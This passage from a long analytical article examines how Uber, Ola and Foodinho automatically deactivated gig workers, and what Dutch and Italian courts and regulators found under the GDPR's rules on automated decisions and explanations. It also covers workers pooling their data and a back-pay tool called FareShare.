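A reviewer might meet all these conditions and still usually defer to the software. Two other rulings bear on that problem, including the appeal court's decision about Ola on the same day. Ola's software calculated a "fraud probability score" that labelled drivers internally as suspicious or not. According to Zwenne, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision, regardless of what Ola decided next, because the score determined whether Ola took further measures. A bad score was also a serious accusation, which could lead to a report to the transport regulator and the loss of a taxi licence.

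The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automatically calculated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice to make, carry out or end a contract depends mainly on it. Zwenne stresses the word "mainly". A score that the lender's staff can reject but nearly always follow still falls under Article 22.

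SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies, whereas Uber's software and reviewers belong to the same company, so the ruling applies to Uber only by analogy. But the reasoning still fits Uber well. If fraud reviewers rely mainly on the software's flag, the important decision is made when the software produces it. A platform that wants to show otherwise needs evidence of how often, and why, its reviewers reject the software's flags.

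The share of flags that reviewers overturn, like the reversal rate on appeal, doesn't show how many flags were wrong. A platform could test its reviewers more directly by slipping flags that investigators already know to be false into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

### What the ruling proves

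The appeal court found that Uber had failed to back up its claim. That is weaker than finding that the reviewers approved every flag without reading it. Uber may have had conscientious reviewers but presented its case badly. It also had a reason to withhold details of its anti-fraud process, which it argued were trade secrets that fraudsters could use to avoid detection.

Secrecy explains only part of the gap, though. Uber could have said how many flags the team had overturned without helping fraudsters get around the software, and it could have described a few anonymous cases without revealing its rules. It also had time to prepare this information, since more than two years passed between the filing of the lawsuit and the appeal ruling.

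Uber may have had another reason not to disclose the share of flags its reviewers overturned. A high share would have shown that the reviewers were useful but also that the software often blocked innocent drivers, while a low share would have made the reviews look symbolic. Either figure could have hurt the company, so its silence is less damning than it first appears. The silence is still some evidence against Uber, because proof of active reviewers would have helped it win this case.

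The ruling also leaves open whether the drivers committed fraud. According to BDK Advokati, the court considered whether Uber had broken the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access to data, and a company can break those rules even when its accusation is true. The court found deactivations wrongful because of how Uber made them, without deciding whether the accusations were true. Any of the three drivers who won could have done what Uber accused them of, and the driver who lost could have been innocent.

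The drivers mainly won a right to information about the decisions, which led to a further dispute over whether Uber had disclosed enough. That is much less than the six drivers won by default, and it doesn't count as a reversal on the measures set out earlier. But the appeal tested the company's description of human review against the evidence, which the default judgment could not do, and found the evidence inadequate for three of the four drivers.

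Four cases are far too few to estimate how often Uber's reviews were nominal. The drivers were also not a random sample, since they had a union's support and were willing to spend years in court. The result is still informative about other drivers because Uber described a standard procedure, in which the same team followed the same protocols for every driver. If Uber had good general evidence that the procedure worked, it could have presented that evidence in all four cases.

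When the dispute returned to the district court in October 2023, Uber argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and the judge rejected the argument, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU write there that the appeal court had found the reviews to be "nothing more than a symbolic act", which is stronger than the court's cautious wording. Uber made the same argument about permanent deactivations when the Dutch authority fined it in 2026, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*.

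### The block before the review

Both sides in the Amsterdam case argued mainly about permanent deactivation, but the clearest evidence of an automated decision concerned the temporary block at the start of the process. The district court concluded in 2021, from Uber's own explanation, that software imposed this block without any human involvement. According to Zwenne's extracts, the drivers gained nothing from this finding because the court considered the block's effect too brief to be significant under Article 22. Uber had said that it restored access as soon as a driver got in touch.

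That reasoning depends on how quickly drivers can reach someone and whether Uber then restores their access. A driver who gets through within an hour might lose one or two fares, but one who waits a week loses far more. The district court relied on Uber's description of the process and cited no figures for how long these blocks lasted. The Dutch data protection authority later took the opposite view. CNIL reports that the decision that led to the authority's 2026 fine counted temporary blocks for suspected fraud as automated decisions in their own right.

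## What did data protection authorities find?

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looked at Uber's deactivations more broadly than the Amsterdam judges could, since the judges had only four drivers' cases and the two sides' submissions. The authority investigated how Uber treated drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. It fined the company €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 and announced the fine four days later. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision. Ireland's regulator imposed that fine, of €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023.

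### Where the authority found no human

The authority objected to Uber's use of software to suspend drivers for suspected fraud, suspend drivers for low customer ratings, and permanently remove drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

In Sterling's two examples of the suspected fraud, the software classified some drivers as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and others as accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Both classifications depend on the driver's intent, which location data can't establish by itself.

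Software will rarely miscalculate an average rating, but a person could still notice that the low scores came from a single bad week.

These findings overlap very little with those of the Amsterdam appeal court, which found that reviews of permanent deactivations for fraud were largely symbolic. The authority's fraud finding covers only suspensions, and its finding on permanent removals concerns ratings. The fine therefore doesn't confirm the court's judgment, and Uber could win its appeal against the fine without affecting that judgment.

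The authority separately found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, places this finding under Article 13 of the GDPR. That article covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Drivers should therefore have learned, well before any block, that software could block their accounts. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the authority did not say how much of the fine was for each finding.

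Kaamel, a compliance company, noted in *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, its analysis after the announcement, that the authority had not published the full decision. Outsiders can't see whether investigators studied Uber's system logs or relied mainly on the company's own account of its process. Kaamel also notes that the announcement does not mention whether Uber invoked any of the exceptions to Article 22. This could matter a great deal on appeal, because if the exception for contracts applied and Uber provided the required safeguards, the absence of a human would not make the decisions unlawful. Uber could argue that it can't run a ride-hailing service without instantly blocking suspected fraudsters, though that argument is hard to defend for a driver who takes long detours.

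### Uber's answer

Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber also said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to the Associated Press report *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026).

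Uber's claim that it never permanently removes drivers through automated systems alone directly contradicts the authority. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying it no longer does this, which would imply that it once did. But Gore-Langton takes Uber's statement from Reuters, where the company's position is "never", so the difference is more likely a loose paraphrase than an admission.

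Uber and the authority might also be describing the same process differently. If an employee approved a weekly list of drivers below the minimum rating, Uber could call that a human decision while the authority called it automated. But CNIL's wording suggests that nobody was involved at all. Only the full decision, or the evidence on appeal, can show whether an employee took part.

The 126 drivers who lost an account over ratings in 2021 were roughly one in 950 of Uber's drivers in Europe, if there were about 120,000 in total. The Dutch authority gave that total in *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, a statement about an earlier fine, as the number of drivers at the time of those infringements. Dividing the later fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which makes the fine look absurd.

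But the 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which could be a far larger group. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a count of affected drivers either. Uber calls the suspensions "usually brief" but gives no median or maximum length, so outsiders can't tell how many drivers waited a week.

Uber has a stronger point about proportion than its critics may like to admit. Suppose that the software wrongly suspended 10% of 120,000 drivers every year, each for a week, and that each lost €100 a day. These are invented numbers, and probably harsh on Uber. The drivers would lose:

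12,000 drivers × 7 days × €100 = €8.4 million a year

Over five years that comes to €42 million, about a twentieth of the fine, which makes the fine hard to defend as a measure of drivers' lost income. The authority instead started from Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion according to PPC Land. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for such infringements, and this one was about 1.85%. A fine of €42 million would have been less than 0.1%, and a company that expected to pay so little, years later and only if a regulator investigated, might reasonably have decided that hiring reviewers wasn't worth the cost. How much weight to give deterrence over harm is a policy choice, and a court may well make it differently.

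### Six years from complaint to fine

The case started when French drivers asked for their data. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain personal data from platforms, worked with Brahim Ben Ali, a leader of the drivers' movement, and 170 others. In *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association says its research revealed that Uber automated deactivations and gave drivers no warning or chance to appeal. The association has an interest in that account, and Uber says its policies let drivers dispute suspensions.

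The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, then complained to CNIL on the drivers' behalf. CNIL and LDH both date the complaint to 2020, though PersonalData.IO gives 2019. LDH added to it in 2021. The complaint covered poor information given to drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated deactivations.

CNIL could not lead the investigation because Uber's main European base is in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

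The complaint first led to fines for matters other than deactivation. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failures of transparency. These included giving drivers the notes explaining their data only in English, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). In July 2024 the authority fined Uber another €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards.

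The drivers' most serious grievance therefore came last, perhaps because it was the hardest to prove. Anyone can check whether a guidance note exists in French, but to establish that no employee took part in a decision, an investigator has to know what happened inside the company between a driver being flagged and being blocked.

A driver whom Uber suspended in 2018 had waited about eight years by the time of the fine. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026 records no final court decision. Digital Watch's *Dutch Watchdog fines Uber €290 million for data transfer violations*, which covers Uber's 2024 fine, estimated that an appeal could take more than four years, during which Uber would not have to pay. If the appeal in this case took that long, it would continue past 2030.

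Uber is contesting all three fines that came out of the French complaint, which total about €1.125 billion. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then had been annulled in court or was still being challenged. Because that figure combines annulled fines with pending cases, it can't be used to estimate Uber's chances, but it does show that an announced fine may not end up being paid.

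### What the drivers received

Any fine Uber pays will go to the Dutch state. The published summaries mention no order to restore accounts, re-examine old suspensions or compensate anyone. So far, the direct result for the 171 drivers is an official finding that supports their complaint.

Later drivers may have gained more. The authority reports that Uber has stopped the violations. If a person now checks a flag before Uber blocks the driver, innocent drivers who would previously have lost income could keep working. The fine can't have caused this change, because the conduct it punishes ended in 2022. The investigation, which began by April 2021, might have, but so might the Amsterdam lawsuits that Uber was defending at the time. Nobody has published a test of how well the new process works.

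The earlier fine over transparency shows how long workers can wait to benefit from a regulator's finding. LDH explained in *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024) that the drivers should finally get access to their data, but only once the authorities had dealt with Uber's appeal. The drivers wanted the data for French labour tribunals, where many were trying to prove that they were Uber's employees.

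Compensation for the drivers would require another case. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who founded PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action against Uber on their behalf. LDH's lawyer, Jérôme Giusti, had said in 2024 that his clients were considering a group claim. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) describes a separate lawsuit over how Uber's software sets pay.

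To win the planned suit, a driver would have to prove that the unlawful automation caused a loss, which the regulator did not have to do. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the rules is not enough by itself. A record of normal earnings would make the loss from the block easy enough to show, but Uber could reply that a careful reviewer would have suspended the same driver anyway. The court would then have to decide whether the driver really did take needless detours, and the fine does not help with that question. Under Uber's usual seven-year limit, the trip records from 2018 may also be gone unless the company preserved them for the dispute.

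### Foodinho's two fines in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had earlier issued more detailed orders to the delivery platform Foodinho. Foodinho is the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, a Spanish company whose couriers deliver restaurant meals and shopping. About 19,000 couriers worked for Foodinho in Italy at the time of the Garante's inspection, which began in 2019. After the inspection, the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021.

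The inspectors examined the scoring system that decided which couriers could book the best shifts. Couriers scored higher if they accepted orders promptly and delivered a lot of them, and lower if they refused orders or responded slowly. Feedback from customers and restaurants also affected the score. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to couriers or made sure its results were accurate. Foodinho also had no procedure for couriers to reach a person, respond to a decision or contest it.

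Most of this concerned reduced access to shifts, which is milder than deactivation. A courier with a poor score kept the account but found the busy shifts already taken. In practice the difference can be small, since a courier who gets no shifts earns no more than one whose account is blocked. Reduced access is also harder to detect, because a courier who sees few free shifts may think that business is slow.

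The Garante ordered Foodinho to check that the data in its systems were accurate and relevant, partly to reduce the risk that errors would cut a courier's deliveries or exclude them from the platform. The company also had to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback and give couriers a way to challenge automated decisions. These orders addressed the cause of the errors, which a fine alone does not do. Foodinho had 60 days to start correcting the violations and another 90 to finish the work on its algorithms.

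Foodinho's later conduct is discouraging. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Glovo courier, died in a road accident in Florence while making deliveries. The company then sent a message to his account saying it had deactivated him for failing to comply with its terms and conditions. The message doesn't prove that software made the decision, but anyone who had read it knowing that he had died would have stopped it.

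Press reports of the message prompted a new investigation, and in November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 couriers. More than three years after its first decision, the Garante again found that the company used automated systems to score couriers and assign orders without properly securing their rights to obtain human intervention and contest the results. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account, and banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities.

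The ban is the clearest example in either country of a regulator removing a possible cause of wrongful blocks. A courier can't lose work over a failed face match if the platform no longer runs the check. But face checks also catch people working on borrowed or stolen accounts, so Foodinho has to find another way to identify them.

The second Italian case also shows why the Dutch authority's report that Uber has stopped its violations needs checking. Foodinho had precise instructions and deadlines, but when news of a courier's death prompted the Garante to investigate again, it still found similar failures. Without that news coverage, the failures might have continued for longer, and couriers would have had to discover them individually when their accounts were blocked.

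### What access to the system adds

A driver who goes to court can usually offer a notice, some trip records and a personal account of what happened. A regulator can get more evidence, because the GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for an investigation and inspect a company's premises and equipment. An investigator could then compare the time each account was flagged with the time it was blocked. If thousands of blocks came within a second of the flags, that would show that no person had read the files, without any need to argue about what a reviewer was thinking.

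An investigator can also see the cases that never reach a court. Everyone who sues over a deactivation is someone whom the platform did not clear, so even a hundred lawsuits would tell a judge nothing about how often reviewers reject a flag. A random sample of flags, including those that led to nothing, would. Suppose that reviewers clear a share *r* of all flags. The chance that a sample of *n* flags contains no cleared driver is:

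(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If reviewers cleared 5% of flags, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that a sample of 100 contained no cleared drivers. An investigator who found none could be fairly confident that the reviewers almost never disagreed with the software. That would be much better evidence that the review was nominal than a company's failure to produce examples, which was all the Amsterdam appeal court had. The Dutch authority may have checked a sample like this, but its published summaries don't describe its methods.

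Investigators could use the same sample to estimate the missing error rate if they also checked the drivers' explanations, but neither authority has published one. Both found faults in how the platforms made decisions but did not determine how many of the accused workers were innocent. A single well-documented court case can provide better evidence of whether a worker was innocent, because a judge can hear the driver and look at the route.

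Regulators also impose fines in very few cases. PPC Land cites European statistics in which the Dutch authority did so in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, or about three in every 10,000. Many of the others may have been trivial or ended with a warning, but a platform could reasonably expect that any given complaint would not lead to a fine. Complaints also depend on people knowing their rights. The authority's survey, published in April 2026, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. Even with the support of a human rights organisation and a group of data specialists, the French drivers' case took six years.

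## Did the right to an explanation help drivers contest decisions?

The French drivers' complaint took six years to produce a fine for automated deactivations. A driver who knew exactly what an accusation was based on might clear it up in days with a dashcam recording or a passenger's message. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can make a subject access request, which legally requires an organisation to hand over the personal data it holds on them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision about that person, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decision's significance and likely consequences.

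Gellert and colleagues write that they and many other scholars had expected these rules to have no practical effect. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain how its software deducted money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation before. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and the role of each, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful.

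### What a driver would need to know

A driver accused of fraud needs to know the details of the accusation to contest it. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), the company's software may flag a driver for faking GPS signals if the driver's location jumps across the city in a way that doesn't match real driving. An honest driver with a faulty phone could produce the same pattern. To show that the phone was at fault, the driver would need to know which trip Uber suspected, which rule it triggered and which location readings Uber relied on. The driver could then look for dashcam footage from that hour, or show that the jump happened in a tunnel.

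Knowing how much each factor counts also helps a driver contest a decision. In an invented example, a platform's software adds three points for each location jump and one for each cancelled trip, and blocks the account at ten points. A driver with three jumps and two cancellations has 11 points. Getting one cancellation excused would leave 10 points, so the block would stand, but getting one jump excused would leave 8, which would lift it. A driver who knows only that both factors count can't tell which one to contest.

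Privacy International's *Accompany all algorithmic decisions with an explanation* recommends that platforms go further and, when they suspend a worker for suspected GPS faking, disclose whether other workers in the area also reported location problems. That could be the best evidence an innocent driver has, and no driver could collect it alone. The campaign group also wants platforms to state who reviewed a deactivation and how long the review took, which would show when a review took only 30 seconds.

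Uber already produces some of this information. It reports that its reviewers receive clear explanations of what triggered a GPS flag. In the same passage, it says only that it informs drivers if the reviewers restrict their accounts, and that drivers can then submit evidence. Passing on the relevant part of the reviewers' explanation would take little extra work, so the main obstacle today is probably Uber's unwillingness to share it.

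### What the court ordered in April 2023

In the deactivation case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that three of the four drivers were entitled to an explanation. According to Metikoš, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". In the linked Ola case, WageIndicator reports, the court required information complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Metikoš thinks the court required companies to explain the actual decision, whereas some scholars had argued that the GDPR entitles people only to a general description of how a system works.

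Knowing the factors and their overall weights may still not be enough for a driver to contest a decision. Uber could tell a driver that location jumps count for more than cancellations without identifying the trip on which the driver's location jumped. The driver would have to find that trip by comparing the factors with the trip records from a subject access request.

The Ola case began with data requests from three drivers. The court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about its fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the cases. Drivers were also entitled to some of the data Ola held in a machine-readable format rather than a PDF, which makes it easier to search thousands of trips for suspicious activity. But the case was about access to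 data, so a win could let a driver see a bad score without reversing any decision based on it.

The court also held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. The fourth Uber driver, whom the company had interviewed, therefore lost that claim as well as the one under Article 22. This is strange, because a driver whose case went through an ineffective human review needs an explanation just as much. The requirement is also circular, because drivers have to show that software made the decision before they can learn how the software made it.

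Metikoš criticises the narrow reading and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) compared cases from across the EU. According to Mike's *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), it found national courts divided on the question. The SCHUFA ruling has since reduced the problem, because people can now ask for an explanation of a score that a company mainly relies on, even if an employee signs off the final step.

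Both companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. BDK Advokati explain that the exception Uber invoked covers only the right to a copy of personal data, not information about automated decisions. The court also found a complete refusal disproportionate, since the companies could have given partial information. It left room for a company to withhold particular details if it could justify doing so, so Worker Info Exchange went a little too far in concluding that platforms cannot use trade secrets to deny transparency.

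### Uber's failure to comply

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the explanation they were entitled to. It held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties and would owe another €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, with no upper limit.

According to ADCU, Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as largely symbolic, but had not disclosed the profiling, factors or logic behind the decisions. Uber again said it needed to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge called the failure serious and wrote that Uber might be withholding information to avoid revealing its "business and revenue model". The judge made no finding on this, but the suspicion suggests a commercial motive that has little to do with catching fraudsters.

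The €584,000 penalty equals 146 days at €4,000 a day. It was due to the drivers, and an equal split would give each of them €292,000, which is probably several years' income from driving. A penalty of this size gives a company a strong reason to comply, but this one punished Uber for a missing explanation and did not compensate the drivers for a wrongful deactivation.

Uber's explanation of its decision about a third driver satisfied the court, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023), so Uber could explain at least one fraud decision adequately. The article doesn't describe that explanation, so it doesn't show what a court considers good enough. The other two cases may have involved more sensitive detection methods, but Uber would then have needed to justify withholding those particular details.

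*Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a database entry by the EU agency Eurofound, lists no developments in the case after October 2023. Neither Eurofound nor ADCU reports that any of these drivers regained an account through an explanation. It is also unclear what Uber eventually told the two drivers and how much it paid them.

Even a full explanation would have come three years after the drivers filed their lawsuit. Uber might still have had the trip data by then, but the drivers might have lost the evidence they needed to dispute it, because many dashcams record over old footage within days or weeks.

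### Would explanations help fraudsters?

The companies' objection has some merit. A fraudster who learns that the software detected a location jump can try a smaller one next time, and a group that compares its notices could work out many of the rules.

But fraudsters can learn a lot without any explanation. Suppose that the software blocks anyone whose location jumps by more than a secret limit, somewhere between 0 and 16 kilometres. A fraudster can try a jump of 8 kilometres and see whether the account survives, then try the middle of the remaining range. After *n* attempts, the limit lies within a range of:

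16 / 2ⁿ kilometres

Four attempts would narrow the limit down to a single kilometre. An explanation would speed this up by confirming that the jump caused the block. But the fraudster can already learn most of this from the block, and loses an account with each jump over the limit. Telling a driver which trip looked suspicious, without disclosing the limit, adds fairly little to the risk.

Privacy International suggests that a driver who fails a face check should learn what match percentage the software requires. Disclosing this threshold would give an honest driver some context, but it would also show an impostor what score to aim for. The group also suggests offering a different way to prove identity, which would help the honest driver more than disclosing the threshold would, and help the impostor less.

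Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in 2022 over its privacy notice, which covered automated credit decisions and fraud detection. According to Mike, the authority required the bank to disclose the types of data it uses and the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. Anyone can read a privacy notice before attempting fraud. A platform has less reason to fear explaining a block to one driver afterwards, because far fewer people see the explanation.

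### Dun & Bradstreet and the limits of an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice addressed the conflict over trade secrets in February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of the specific automated decision about them, so that they can contest it. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

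This answers much of platforms' objection about fraud. Uber could show a judge a sensitive detection rule in confidence, and the judge could decide how much the driver needs to know.

*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) is much more critical of the ruling, which excludes information too technical for a layperson, including the mathematical formula behind a decision. The company therefore chooses the explanation, although it has an interest in avoiding blame, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the explanation is accurate. Some complex models also allow several contradictory explanations of the same result. Sending disputes to overworked regulators and courts gives companies an easy way to delay.

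A driver accused over a single trip has less need for the missing formula, because he can prove that the car was in a tunnel without it. But he does need an accurate explanation. If a platform cites one late delivery when other data produced the score, the courier can disprove the accusation and still lose the appeal. Uber's fraud software in the Amsterdam case applied dozens of rules, so the company should have been able to identify which ones a driver had triggered. A platform that uses a complex learned model would find it harder to identify what led to a decision.

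The ruling may also influence explanations under the EU's AI Act. Article 86 requires organisations using certain AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision, and Covington expects courts to draw on Dun & Bradstreet when interpreting that article (*CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*, 2025).

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on a draft of more practical advice about explanations, according to PPC Land. The draft, which is not binding, covers the boundary between general and specific explanations, and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. Both issues were central to the drivers' dispute with Uber.

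Article 15 also helps only drivers who make a request. The authority's April survey found gaps in awareness of the right to human intervention but did not measure awareness of the right to an explanation. Drivers who know their rights still have to find the request form. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided on its €10 million fine in 2023, it examined how easily drivers could reach Uber's online form for access requests. PPC Land describes obstructed access as one of the reasons for the fine.

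### From an explanation to a restored account

Article 15 entitles a driver to information but does not require anyone to reopen the account. The driver can use the information in an internal appeal, but the same company decides the appeal. Mike argues that explanations are necessary but not enough without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the decision. The Amsterdam case supports this, because Uber refused the drivers' requests until a court ordered it to answer, and two drivers then needed a second ruling because its answers were inadequate.

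Better explanations could still improve internal appeals by helping innocent drivers send the right evidence. A platform could test this by giving a random half of deactivated drivers a detailed explanation and the other half its standard notice. Uber already uses randomised tests to develop its features. Investigators would need to check whether the reinstated drivers were innocent, because detailed explanations might also help guilty drivers invent better excuses.

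Explanations are probably more useful to a driver who can take them to someone outside the platform. For example, a London driver fighting to keep a taxi licence could show a magistrate that an accusation of fraud rests on one bad GPS reading. The underlying data can also serve as evidence. In a lawsuit over pay, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, economists used trip data from drivers' access requests to estimate how much income the drivers had lost because of Uber's software.

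## What did evidence collected by workers show?

A driver who gets his data from a platform can check an accusation against his own trips. If hundreds of drivers pool their data, they can also check the company's claims about its whole system. Worker Info Exchange, the British group behind the Amsterdam data cases, files subject access requests for workers partly for this purpose. In 2021 it reported making more than 500 requests to seven platforms in eight months, including Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO Worker Info Exchange publishes new report on data-driven exploitation*.

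Each worker signs a mandate and proves their identity through an outside service, but Worker Info Exchange wrote that most gig platforms refused to accept this. Platforms have good reason to be careful before handing over years of someone's movements, but each refusal also keeps the pool of worker data smaller. Ola argued in Amsterdam that the requests were an abuse of data protection rights because Worker Info Exchange and the drivers' union were involved. The appeal court rejected this argument in April 2023, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023).

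Platforms can also remove useful details. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* reports that an earlier ruling let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers. Blurring hides home addresses, but a driver accused of taking a needless detour may need those points to show that the route made sense.

### What pooled data can and can't show

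The best example of workers pooling their data is a study of pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had requested their data through Worker Info Exchange. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, and the researchers spent two years working with the group and its drivers to interpret them. The researchers then compared the periods before and after 2023, when Uber began varying passengers' fares and drivers' pay independently.

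Uber had said its share of fares remained stable at 25%. The pooled data supported this for the mean share, but the median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half the fare. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour than before. No driver could have found this alone, because Uber had stopped showing drivers what each passenger paid.

The study doesn't cover deactivations, but the same method could. If platforms included every flag in their responses, even those that reviewers had cleared, researchers could count how often reviewers disagreed with the software. Uber never gave the Amsterdam court that number.

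Two problems with the pay data would also affect such a count. The 258 drivers chose to join the scheme, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that people who have had trouble with Uber may be more likely to join. Uber also decides what its files contain. From February 2022, a field called "original fare" apparently stopped recording what the passenger had paid, and the researchers couldn't calculate Uber's share for a year. Similarly, a field marked "manual review" wouldn't show an outsider whether the reviewer had opened the file.

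The requests that PersonalData.IO helped 171 French drivers make are probably the most consequential use of pooling so far, because they led to the Dutch fine. Even in that case, the drivers' files couldn't show whether an employee had taken part in a decision.

### Logs, screenshots and dashcams

Even a few data requests can reveal what a platform records. In *Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests*, Perrig (2023) studied food couriers in western Switzerland in 2017 and 2018. He told ten couriers that they could request their data. Six did, and four received it and shared it with him.

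The responses came from two platforms and contained two kinds of file. One was a profile with the courier's ratings, number of trips and average trip time. The other was a log of the time and location of each change in the courier's status, for example from "en route" to "at restaurant". Because such a log separates waiting for food from riding, it could clear the late courier in the imaginary example at the start if most of the delay occurred at restaurants.

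The log isn't fully reliable, though. Perrig found that some couriers tapped "arrived at restaurant" while still around the corner, to improve their average times. Tapping early would make a courier's wait at the restaurant look longer than it was. The location data could expose the false taps, so a careful reviewer would need to check the log against it.

Workers who can't get a log often rely on screenshots, or on photos like those that helped the delivery worker Lucy M. get her Favor account back. Drivers also install dashcams in case a passenger makes a false complaint, according to Rao and colleagues, who drew partly on posts in two Reddit forums. Footage is good evidence about an argument or dangerous driving, but it is less useful against an accusation of account sharing unless the camera also shows who was driving. The forum posts can't show how often platforms accept dashcam footage,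 and Mr Chen in San Jose lost his appeal even though he offered footage.

Some drivers on the forums said complaining on a platform's social media pages got a faster response than appealing. If so, the outcome may depend on how much attention a worker can attract as well as on the evidence.

### FareShare and the cost of being locked out

A driver who proves that a deactivation was wrongful may still have lost months of income. Washington State's appeals system can award back pay, but somebody has to calculate it. Rao and colleagues built FareShare to do this for the Drivers Union, which represents deactivated drivers there. The calculation uses the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, or 84 days:

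back pay before interest = (earnings over 84 days ÷ 84) × days deactivated

Suppose a driver earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks and then lost access for 60 days. The daily average is $150, so the claim is $9,000 plus 12% interest. Seattle's original rules also set a standard amount of $200 a day when the company neither supplied the driver's earnings nor accepted the driver's figures. That would bring this driver's claim to $12,000, so the company would have had a reason to cooperate.

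The formula is simple, but collecting the numbers was slow. Union staff photographed each week's earnings on the driver's phone and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. They sometimes lost track of which year they were looking at, and they had to schedule another appointment if weeks were missing. Drivers who were completely locked out of the app couldn't open their earnings.

With FareShare, the driver signs in to an Uber or Lyft account, and a data company called Argyle copies the trip and payment records, which takes two to 24 hours. A union lawyer then enters the deactivation date, and the tool calculates the back pay and produces a report for arbitration.

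The researchers spent six months discussing the union's needs with its staff and then tested the tool for three months from the end of December 2024. During the test, 122 users connected 178 accounts. Data arrived for 143 of these but not for the other 35 (20%). In March 2025 the researchers also visited the union's office, where they watched seven staff members interview ten drivers and watched two lawyers prepare reports.

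With the tool, collecting a driver's earnings data took two or three minutes instead of about 25, and preparing a report took about two minutes instead of two to three hours. The researchers say the tool "could" save over 95% of the total time, which matches these figures. The real saving at the interview was smaller because staff kept taking screenshots for the lawyers, who wanted both kinds of evidence. The times before the tool were also partly staff estimates.

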